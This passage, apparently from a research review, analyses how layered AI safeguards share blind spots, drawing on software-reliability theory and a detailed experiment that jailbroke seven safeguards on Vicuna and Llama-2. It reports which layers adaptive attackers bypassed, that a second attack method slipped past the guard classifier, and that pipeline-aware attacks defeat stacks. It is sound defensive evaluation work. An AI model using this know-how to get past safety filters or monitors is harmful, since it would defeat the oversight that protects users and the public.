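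Some evidence also suggests that masking is rare even in larger programs, at least when one bug would have to hide another. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, put old bugs back into 25 Apache projects, two at a time, and checked whether the tests that caught the bugs separately still failed. They estimate that more than 99% did. Their theoretical explanation is that, for masking to happen, a later function that receives a wrong value has to produce the right output by luck. If it has $n$ possible outputs and all are equally likely, the chance is $1/n$. That is tiny for a function that can return any of a large range of whole numbers, but it would be one half for a filter with two possible verdicts.

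These rates are all poor guides to AI safeguards, because developers deliberately add a second filter to catch what the first one misses. A good stack should therefore mask errors much more often than a compiler does, and the better it does this, the less you can learn about any single layer from an end-to-end pass. Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate results during system tests, and this advice applies even more strongly to a stack.

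### What to send to a later filter

An output filter needs tests on what the earlier layers let through today, and also on what it would face if they failed.

Testers collect the cases that currently get through by sending harmful requests into the stack and recording the model's answers, which they then run through the output filter. These are relevant inputs in Rosenblum's sense, although real attackers will send a different mix. A decent input filter leaves very few of them. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filtered system, for example, produced only 17 answers. If an output filter blocked all 17, its true miss rate on such cases could still plausibly be as high as 16%. Testers need either far more requests or skilled attackers who can find ways past the input filter.

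To find out what would happen if the earlier layers failed, testers have to bypass them. Switching off the input filter isn't enough, because refusal training is also one of these layers. Testers can easily get harmful answers from a helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Many will be answers to plain requests that the input filter would normally stop. The output filter has to catch these if an update breaks the input filter, or if another team uses the output filter in a product without one. A developer who tunes the output filter only on the disguised cases that reach it today could make it worse at catching the plain ones, and ordinary traffic wouldn't reveal the problem.

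Whenever an earlier layer changes, testers should collect a new set of the cases that get through. The helpful-only model's answers stay useful when only the input filter changes, but a new main model may write differently. The complete stack still needs its own tests because some faults, like the one that let through 600 words of French, come from how two layers interact.

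## What the miss rates of single layers imply for the whole

Testing each layer separately doesn't give a developer enough information to calculate how much harm the whole stack lets through. For two layers, the calculation requires each layer's miss rate and the extent to which they miss the same requests, but separate tests provide only the miss rates.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose both layers receive the same harmful requests. Let $m_1$ be 1 when layer 1 misses a request and 0 when it catches it, and define $m_2$ the same way for layer 2. The averages of $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $m_1m_2$ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

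The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation $\rho$ multiplied by both standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Therefore

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each of two layers misses 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, the correlation $\rho$ is 0 and the joint miss rate is 1%. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the joint miss rate rises by 3.6 percentage points to 4.6%. Testing each layer separately would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

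The joint miss rate also equals $p_1$ times layer 2's conditional miss rate, which is its miss rate on the requests that layer 1 missed. With a correlation of 0.4, that conditional rate is 46%, although layer 2 misses only 10% of requests overall. This version of the formula is more practical because testers can measure the conditional rate directly. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a positive correlation shrinks the benefit of a second layer without removing it. Here, adding layer 2 still reduces the miss rate from 10% to 4.6%.

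A correlation is harder to interpret when the layers have different miss rates. Suppose layer 1 misses 1% of requests, layer 2 misses 10%, and layer 2 misses everything that layer 1 misses. Layer 2 then adds nothing, but the correlation is only 0.30. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest correlation that is possible when $p_1 \le p_2$:

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

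The correlation between two layers' misses can reach 1 only if their miss rates are equal, so a correlation of 0.3 can mean anything from a modest overlap in what they miss to a second layer that catches nothing the first one misses.

The formula also requires both layers to judge the same input, so it may not hold when one layer rewrites the prompt for the next.

### Why separate development doesn't prevent shared misses

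Two layers can have correlated misses without affecting each other. In the earlier example of two filters, nine tenths of the harmful requests were plainly worded and the rest were disguised as fiction. The filters missed 1% and 2% of the plain requests and 50% and 40% of the disguised ones. Their overall miss rates were therefore 5.9% and 5.8%, and multiplying these would give a joint miss rate of 0.34%. But even if the filters' misses are independent within each group, the real joint miss rate is 2.0%, about six times higher. The correlation between their misses is 0.30, entirely because the disguised requests are hard for both filters.

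Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved a general version of this. They imagined all the programmers who might write a program to a given specification. For each input $x$, they defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of the resulting programs that would fail on it, which later authors call the input's *difficulty*. If you pick two programs at random, independently of each other, they both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all the inputs that arrive,

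$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult, and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, even programs written in complete isolation from each other will fail together more often than if their failures were independent.

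Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 in one set of conditions and 0.6 in another. If you choose the conditions at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

When most inputs are easy, multiplying the miss rates of single layers can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give an invented example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly and all failures fall in the remaining 1%. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two fail together on 0.37%, so when one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time. Multiplying their individual failure rates would give a joint rate of 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of 110.

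Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many programs a system would need if it took a majority vote and each program failed on two in 10,000 inputs. Getting the system below one failure in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but 17 with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable. They had to assume that spread because almost no data existed.

Any layer in a stack of safeguards can block a request by itself, so a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it. If a developer builds $n$ layers by the same method, the joint miss rate in this model is $E[\theta^n]$, where $\theta$ is the probability that one such layer misses a given harmful request. Adding layers quickly reduces misses on moderately difficult requests, but it doesn't help with requests that every layer built this way would miss. If those make up 0.5% of harmful requests,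 the joint miss rate will never fall below 0.5%, no matter how many layers the developer adds.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

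This produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99% of the cases.

If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, given their individual failure rates. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Students at one university having the same teachers doesn't explain the shared failures either, because in a preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

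One shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. This fault made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37. The first program failed in all 37 cases where the second did, so it would have been useless as a backup there. The correlation between their failures is still only about 0.40, because their failure rates differ.

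Knight and Leveson offer two explanations for why so many of the remaining faults were shared. Some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone. Compilers and tests may also catch most of the mistakes that only one programmer makes, leaving the shared ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Developers who tune two filters against the same public list of jailbreaks may have this problem too. Both filters improve, but the jailbreaks they still miss are more likely to be ones the list leaves out.

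The experiment has obvious limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, most of the students had little work experience, and everyone solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson themselves say that they don't know whether the result extends to other programs. (The most experienced real-time programmer in the group did produce several of the common faults, though.)

Redundancy still helped. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs into groups of three with a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But reliability varied so much that some groups were considerably worse than some single programs. The average is a good reason to use several versions, but a developer can't infer from it how good a particular combination is. This matters again for ordinary software because language models have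 made extra versions of a program easy to write, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them.

### Layers that find different things difficult

Eckhardt and Lee's result is so pessimistic partly because both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the programs to come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail is then

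$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B and vice versa, and the pair then misses fewer inputs than it would if the two methods failed independently.

This possibility is real but hard to rely on. Littlewood and colleagues report one negative correlation in experimental data, but call that case rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. Littlewood and Miller's model supports the more modest advice to build layers by different methods when those methods are equally good.

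Choosing a pair of filters is harder when some filters miss more than others, because the two with the lowest miss rates may not work best together. Two filters that miss the same 5% of harmful requests still miss 5% when combined, while two that each miss 10%, but never the same request, miss none. A developer choosing among these four by individual miss rate would pick the worse pair.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these ideas to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. They recommend choosing each layer to be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. To do this, the developer needs miss rates for each type of attack instead of one overall figure. With those rates, the developer can also put a ceiling on the joint miss rate without assuming independence, because two layers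 together can't miss more of any type than the better one misses alone:

$$P(\text{both miss}) \le \sum_i P(\text{type } i)\,\min(p_{A|i},\, p_{B|i})$$

For the two filters facing plain and disguised requests, the ceiling on the pair's miss rate is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 4.9\%$. The better filter alone misses 5.8%, so the pair is certain to do better on that mix of requests. Multiplying the two filters' overall miss rates gives a much lower figure, 0.34%, but the pair isn't guaranteed to achieve it.

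Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to verify by testing that two AI layers fail independently, at least to the level that high assurance requires, although tests can support modest confidence and sometimes reveal a dependence. They call it simplistic to multiply two failure rates of one in 10,000 and claim a combined rate of one in 100 million. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and these don't seem to become rarer as developers collect more cases.

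### Common causes

Reliability engineers often summarise shared failures with a *beta factor*, which Yang describes as the conditional probability that a common cause also disables the other channels. In the usual calculation, a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once, such as the failure of a shared power supply, and the rest are independent.

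The two-channel shutdown system shows how much a small $\beta$ matters. With yearly tests and independent failures, its average probability of failure on demand was 0.0026. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from common causes, this becomes approximately

$$\frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2} + \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2}{3} = 0.0044 + 0.0021 \approx 0.0065$$

The system now fails in about one emergency in 155 instead of one in 390. Common causes account for a tenth of each channel's failures but two thirds of the system's. A third channel would nearly eliminate the 0.0021 probability of failure from independent faults, but would leave the 0.0044 from common causes unchanged.

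For AI safeguards, the common cause could be training data that several filters share. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that it could also be the protected model itself. Many safeguards read the model's internal state or depend on how it responds, so an input that disrupts its normal behaviour may mislead several of them together. But the beta factor fits filters less well than power supplies. The simple beta model assumes that a failure affects either one channel or all of them, while a disguised request might get past three filters out of five.

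In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared causes of failure among methods of *alignment*, which aim to make an AI system itself behave safely. They begin with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai then checked seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capability or a model that pretends to be aligned. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training practice: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI rates highly, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. They judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions.

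They found less overlap between debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts. The only weakness these two shared was that a model might generalise from its training in dangerous ways. Six of the seven techniques had that weakness.

Dung and Mai call their conceptual study exploratory. They assigned the ratings by argument and did not measure any failure rates or correlations. Some ratings are also unsettled. For instance, in their table they rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or to collusion between AI systems, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Even where the ratings are right, two techniques with a common weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. The study gives good reasons to expect positive correlations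 between the failures of today's standard training methods, but it can't be used to estimate $\rho$ in the formula.

### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang proposes a way to express the overlap as a number of layers. Let $g$ be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$. The number of *multiplication-equivalent layers* is

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}$$

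The effective number of layers is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. Two layers that each miss 10% independently have a joint miss rate of 1%, so their effective number is 2. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the joint miss rate is 4.6% and the effective number is 1.34.

The lowest possible score depends on the miss rates. A stack can't miss more than its best layer does, so the joint miss rate is highest when the other layers miss everything that the best one misses. This *perfect coupling* gives the floor

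$$n_{\text{mult}} \ge \frac{\ln(\min p_i)}{\ln g}$$

The floor is 1 for two layers that each miss 10%, and 1.33 for layers that miss 1% and 10%. A developer could therefore see almost the same score for a second layer that does nothing (1.33) and for one that more than halves the miss rate (1.34). Yang sensibly reports the floor next to every score, along with a version of the score rescaled so that 0 means perfect coupling and 1 means independence. On that scale, the useless layer scores 0 and the useful one scores 0.34.

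A high score doesn't make a stack safe, since two independent layers that each miss half of all requests also score 2. The score describes how well the layers complement each other, but the joint miss rate still determines how much harm gets through. If a test finds no joint misses, the score has no definite value because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Yang reports only a lower limit.

### A clean test with a dead layer

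Even an end-to-end test, which measures the joint miss rate directly, can leave a developer badly mistaken about the stack. Suppose layer A misses 1% of harmful requests, and the developer believes that layer B misses 10%, independently of A. The developer would then expect the stack to let through 0.1%. But somebody has switched B off, so the stack lets through 1%.

The developer tries 300 harmful requests and none gets through. The chance of this is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%, if B is working, and $0.99^{300}$, or 5%, if B is off. A clean result is about 15 times as likely with B working, so it is fairly good evidence that B is working. With 100 requests, the chances are 90% and 37%, so the evidence is weak.

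All of this depends on A missing 1% of the requests in this test. If the developer has tuned A on similar requests and it misses only 0.1% of them, the chance of a clean result in 300 trials is 97% with B working and 74% with B off, so the developer learns almost nothing about B from a clean result. Sending three harmful texts directly to B would be far more informative. If B were off, all three would get through. If B were working and missed 10% of such texts independently, the chance of all three getting through would be one in 1,000.

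The clean test is also weaker evidence about the whole stack than it looks. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is approximately $3/n$ (the *rule of three*). For 300 trials the bound is 1%, the same as A's miss rate alone. To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 clean trials, and a stack with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of completing them without a failure.

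Littlewood and colleagues ask for 99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test on this scale for the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The trials have to resemble real use, and 300 rewordings of ten requests provide much less evidence than 300 separate requests. Cautious testers also start counting again after every fix, because a fix can introduce a new fault.

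Now suppose a new attack raises A's miss rate to 50%. The developer expects B to catch nine tenths of what A misses and keep the stack's rate at 5%. Instead, the stack lets through 50%. The dead layer was costing 0.9 percentage points during the test, and now it costs 45. (Even the 5% was optimistic, since it assumes that the new attack doesn't make requests any harder for B.)

### Attackers choose the cases

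A joint miss rate is an average over some mix of requests, and attackers choose their own mix. Together, the two filters let through 2.0% of all requests, plain and disguised, but 20% of the disguised ones. An attacker who notices that disguises work will send only disguised requests, and the joint miss rate will rise tenfold without any change to the filters.

The attacker can also look for wordings that both filters miss every time. Someone who tried unrelated requests at random would need about 50 attempts on average to get past these filters once, and an adaptive attacker may need fewer. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it. Requests that use such a wording succeed close to 100% of the time, whatever the average success rate is.

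Some security specialists have argued that probabilities are therefore the wrong tool for deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because the defender still has to choose between designs without knowing which attack will come next or when. They are right about that, and their rates by type of attack are more useful than a single average, since the developer can at least see the 20%. But an attacker isn't limited to the types the developer thought of. Yang, who measured overlap on fixed cases without an adaptive attacker, warns that a score near 2 does not protect against someone who aims at the joint misses.

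Alotaibi and Ahmed explain why letting attackers work on each layer separately and combining their success rates can also give a wrong estimate for the whole stack. An attacker may beat one filter with unusually fluent text and another with text that hides its meaning, and neither text may get past both. Requests that get past every layer can then be much rarer than the separate results suggest, or an attacker may find one wording that works on all of them. Developers can't tell which is true of their own stack until somebody attacks it with all the layers in place.

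## An experiment that attacked seven safeguards separately and together

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time, then attacked the assembled stack, and compared the results. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to show a difference, the stack let through more harmful answers and refused more harmless requests than expected from the separate tests.

### The safeguards, the models and the attacker

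Most of the results come from Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model from 2023 with weak refusal training. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which is about as old and the same size but refuses far more readily. They put the same seven safeguards around each model:

- A *likelihood filter* blocks prompts that contain a stretch of very improbable text.
- A *token-anomaly check* blocks prompts with unusual tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.
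- Two *probes* read the model's internal activations and block prompts that look harmful. One reads an early part of the network and the other reads the middle.
- A *guard classifier*, a separate model with eight billion parameters, checks both the prompt and the answer.
- A *refusal-priming prompt* gives the model extra instructions that make it readier to refuse.
- A *perturbation aggregator* makes several altered copies of the prompt, gets an answer to each, and returns one from the majority, whether the majority refused or complied.

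The stack applies them in this order, except that the guard's check of the answer comes last. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the likelihood filter, the token-anomaly check and the probes so that each would block about 1% of an unrelated collection of ordinary instructions.

The attacker had 100 goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set, each a harmful behaviour to obtain from the model. The attacker was adaptive, using an automated search to tailor its prompts to the defence it faced. The search ran separately against each safeguard, the whole stack and the bare model, which still had its refusal training. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran everything three times with different random seeds, making 300 attempts per defence. A language model that had taken no part in the search then graded the answers for harmful content.

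Each search against a safeguard started from prompts that the search against the bare model had produced, so it had a head start. The success rate against the bare model is therefore a minimum, and a slightly higher rate against a safeguard doesn't mean the safeguard helped the attacker.

### Three things to measure

Two filters can be vulnerable to the same behaviour without failing on the same prompt. People could easily describe either kind of overlap as "the filters fail together", so Alotaibi and Ahmed measure three quantities separately:

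- *Behaviour overlap* is the extent to which the same behaviours succeed against two safeguards when the attacker works on each of them separately.
- *Prompt overlap* is the extent to which two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompts. The formula for joint misses needs this one.
- *Stack success* is the share of behaviours that the attacker obtains from the assembled stack, which is an ordinary end-to-end result.

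Behaviour overlap is the easiest to get from separate component tests, but it leaves open whether any single prompt would get through both layers.

### One layer did nearly all the work

These are the results on Vicuna for each safeguard alone. The false refusals are out of 100 harmless prompts that JailbreakBench pairs with the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Attack success rate | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
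| None | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 26% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 20% |

The guard reduced attack success from 74% to 3%. The aggregator had a small but real effect. The other five made no detectable difference, since their attack success rates were all well within the margin of error around 74%.

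The full stack let through seven of 300 attempts (2%). The guard alone let through nine, a difference too small for this test to distinguish from chance. The guard hid the other layers' failures, so a developer who saw only the full-stack result would probably credit all seven layers.

Some of the weaker layers would have done very well in an ordinary component test. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from an older attack that adds the same text to each request, but none of the 100 prompts from the adaptive search. The middle probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the adaptive ones. Plain requests succeeded only 7% of the time even against the bare model, so a test that used them would have missed most of the danger.

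Alotaibi and Ahmed measured prompt overlap by collecting the final prompts from the eight searches (one for each safeguard and one for the bare model) and sending all 800 to every safeguard. The guard blocked 786 of them. The middle probe blocked 30, the token-anomaly check blocked seven, and the likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none.

The likelihood filter and the early probe therefore failed on exactly the same prompts, and the correlation between their failures was 1. Somebody who saw only this correlation might conclude that the two share a blind spot and that one of them should go. But each of them also had a correlation of 1 with the bare model, because neither had changed anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always sending the shared prompts to the undefended model too, and this example is a very good argument for it. (They measured prompt overlap in only one of the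 three runs, so these figures have no estimate of run-to-run variation.)

### Why two attacks on no safeguard also agree

Similarly, high overlap between the behaviours that succeed against two safeguards does not necessarily mean that the safeguards have similar weaknesses. Across the 15 pairs formed by the six safeguards other than the guard, the correlation between the behaviours that succeeded against one safeguard and those that succeeded against the other was high, ranging from 0.49 to 0.65.

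However, two runs of the same attack against the model without safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded that, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so an excess of 0.026 is not meaningful.

The runs agree because some behaviours are much easier to obtain from Vicuna than others. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula for joint misses gives the share of behaviours that succeed in both runs:

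$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

A behaviour that succeeded in one run succeeded in the other about 90% of the time, compared with about 28% for a behaviour that failed in one run. Eckhardt and Lee described the same varying difficulty for software, but here it comes from the model and the list of behaviours. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that difficulty accounts for 71% of the average correlation between safeguards by one method and 83% by another.

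They found no evidence that any pair of safeguards fails together more than two undefended runs do. They don't conclude that the safeguards fail independently, which would require correlations near zero. They had expected the safeguards to share failures because all of them protect the same model, but testing whether that is the cause would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed, which their experiment didn't do.

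Even the narrower conclusion is weaker evidence about safeguards in general than it seems. Most of these six layers barely affected the attack, so comparing two of them was nearly the same as comparing two undefended runs, and a correlation near 0.62 was almost inevitable. Two filters that each stopped half of the attacks might still share a serious blind spot. Results from the guard, the only strong layer, can't resolve this question either, because it blocked so much that its few failures provide hardly any information about overlap. Its correlations with the other layers were between 0.01 and 0.11. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only when safeguards sometimes fail, and that nobody has yet found a method that works for strong safeguards.

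In *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, an earlier draft of the same study, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) reported different correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, and treated them as evidence that the layers' failures were dependent. Yang quotes that range. The draft had no repeated undefended runs to compare the correlations with. Its searches also shared random seeds, so the attacks on two inactive safeguards could be the same search replayed, making the safeguards look alike. The current version fixes both problems.

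### Six layers without the guard

With the guard in place, nearly every attack fails, leaving little to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore removed it and attacked the other six layers together. The attacker succeeded 57% of the time.

The separate tests would have led a developer to underestimate how often attacks succeed against the six layers together. Multiplying the six success rates, as if the layers failed independently, gives about 14%, which is far too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful prediction by counting the behaviours that had succeeded against all six layers in the separate attacks. That came to 47%, still ten percentage points too low. The best layer let through 65% by itself, so a developer relying on the separate tests would have expected the other five to lower the rate by another 17 points, but they lowered it by only seven.

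They also attacked four pairs of layers. For each pair, the prediction was seven to nine points too low, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between the assembled layers. Such interactions may partly explain the gap for the six-layer stack, but chance in the attack probably explains much of the gap for the pairs. The search is partly random, so it sometimes fails to elicit a behaviour that it could have elicited. The prediction counts a behaviour as safe if any one of the separate searches failed, even by chance. Two runs against the bare model both succeed on about 67% of behaviours, so this method would predict 67% for a system with no safeguards, but the actual rate is 74%. For the pair of probes, which blocked almost nothing, the prediction was 67% and the measured rate was 75%.

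The prediction is too low either way. If chance is the main cause, a developer should be able to remove part of the error by repeating each separate attack several times and counting a behaviour as vulnerable if any attempt succeeds. If interactions are the cause, only an attack on the assembled stack will reveal them.

In the draft, by contrast, the separate tests appeared to exaggerate the danger. The prediction for six layers without the guard was 19%, but the measured figure was 0%. Anyone citing this study for the direction of the error should check which version they are using.

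Stacking safeguards may still be useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose safeguards that cover different mechanisms, but several were useless against this attacker. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, first tested candidate defences against representative attacks. They kept those with a good balance of protection, usefulness and memory use, then tested combinations. A stack built this way should contain fewer layers that add no protection.

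### More false refusals than the layers produce separately

When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven layers separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer, including the eight that the bare model refuses anyway. If combining the layers had changed nothing, the full stack would have refused the same 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone.

Chance in the attack can't explain this gap, because there was no attack, and all three runs gave the same result. Here the layers do seem to interact. Five of the seven safeguards can only block or allow, but the refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the aggregator changes the prompt. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The probes also behave differently, because they read the activations of a model working from altered text.

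On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, another test set for excessive refusals, the stack refused 398. The separate tests had predicted about 90%.

These false refusal rates are much higher than everyday users would see, because the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench deliberately resemble the harmful ones. For example, the middle probe blocked 26% of them but only 1.8% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold. The rates are still useful for comparing configurations. The guard alone had 3% attack success and 26% false refusals, while the full stack had 2% attack success and 83% false refusals. Judging by this attacker alone, a developer would do better to keep only the guard.

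### A second attacker reverses the ranking

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the separate attacks with a second, quite different automated method, which showed that the first had understated how often the guard could be bypassed. The second method got past the guard 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first, even though it tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720. Across the three runs, 55 attempts got past the guard with the second method only, and six with the first only.

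The guard had recognised the first method's prompts as jailbreaks, but it classified many of the second method's prompts as harmless.

The guard lowered the second attacker's success rate from 22% against the bare model to 19%, a difference that could easily be chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard isn't useless because 81% of this attacker's attempts still failed, but that is too generous, since 78% failed without any safeguard.

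The refusal-priming prompt, which had made no difference to the first attacker, reduced the second attacker's success rate from 22% to 7%. With the other five safeguards, the rate ranged from 19% to 24%. A developer who had tested only with the first attacker and kept only the guard would have discarded the one layer that clearly worked against the second.

The result for behaviour overlap did hold up. The second attacker's runs against the bare model had an average correlation of 0.30, and only one of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by 0.03.

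A pipeline's score can also depend on whether the attacker expects a pipeline. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a different pipeline and tested it on a set of catastrophic requests. Existing attacks succeeded 0% of the time, but an attack designed for pipelines succeeded 71% of the time.

### What the second model can and cannot confirm

On Llama-2, the first attacker succeeded against the bare model only 15% of the time. The guard alone reduced the success rate to about 1%, and none of the 300 attempts got through the full stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly say they found no successful attack within their budget, and don't claim that the rate is zero.

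With so few successes, most of the other comparisons became uninformative. The correlation between undefended runs was 0.50, 0.24 or 0.17, depending on which two runs were compared. After two runs, only the 0.50 was available, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. The third run showed that the 0.50 was a fluke. The false refusals were no more informative, because Llama-2 refuses half of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts without any safeguards, and with the stack around it, it refused every harmless prompt in both test sets.

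The comparison without the guard remained valid. The six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the other five layers added no measurable protection.

The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts on Llama-2, but nearly all of those would have failed against the bare model anyway, so the probe's failures still had a correlation of 0.97 with the bare model's. This fits Karne's finding that monitors mostly catch what the model already refuses. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have succeeded. Block rates don't show this difference, so a tester has to run the blocked prompts on the bare model and see which ones work.

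The aggregator may even have helped the attack. On the prompts that the attacker had developed against it, the attack succeeded 53% of the time with the aggregator and 42% without. The difference could be chance, but it has a plausible explanation. The aggregator is designed on the assumption that altering a jailbreak prompt will usually break it. If most of the altered copies work instead, the aggregator follows the majority and returns a harmful answer. Unlike a filter that can only block, it can do this even where the model would have refused the original prompt.

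The 42% is also much higher than the 15% that the attacker achieved by attacking the bare model directly. That search missed prompts that would have worked, so the 15% understates how vulnerable Llama-2 is.

Both models are small and more than three years old, and the attacker got only one prompt per attempt. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested only one order of the layers, and they warn that reordering the seven would create a different system. We can therefore infer very little about a current commercial stack from their exact percentages. But the reasoning errors they uncovered, such as crediting a layer for blocking attacks that would have failed anyway, don't depend on the age of the model.

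### How much of this is grading error?

All these success rates depend on an automated grader, and Alotaibi and Ahmed checked theirs unusually thoroughly. When they gave it the same answer twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time, so they had it judge each answer five times and used the majority verdict.

The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, because it was itself a model with refusal training. A second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted every refusal to grade as a failed attack, an easy mistake, they would have understated the first attacker's success by seven to nine points for most of the safeguards.

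One of them also labelled 618 answers by hand, mainly difficult ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. This person labelled 494 of the answers harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Using the human labels raised the success rates by up to six points but left the conclusion about correlations unchanged.

Other studies have found much larger errors. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same 900 answers and the same instructions, and the share they marked as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Most of that spread came from three small models, which marked harmful answers as evasive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges were only slightly better than chance when the answers came from attacks. Unlike the three small models, these judges mostly overestimated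 the attackers' success, so a developer can't assume the error always goes in one direction.

The model's answers also vary. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts a second time, unchanged, 6.3% of the answers were different, although they had set the model to always choose its most probable next token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how this happens. Computers round off when they add numbers, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on which other prompts the computer is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

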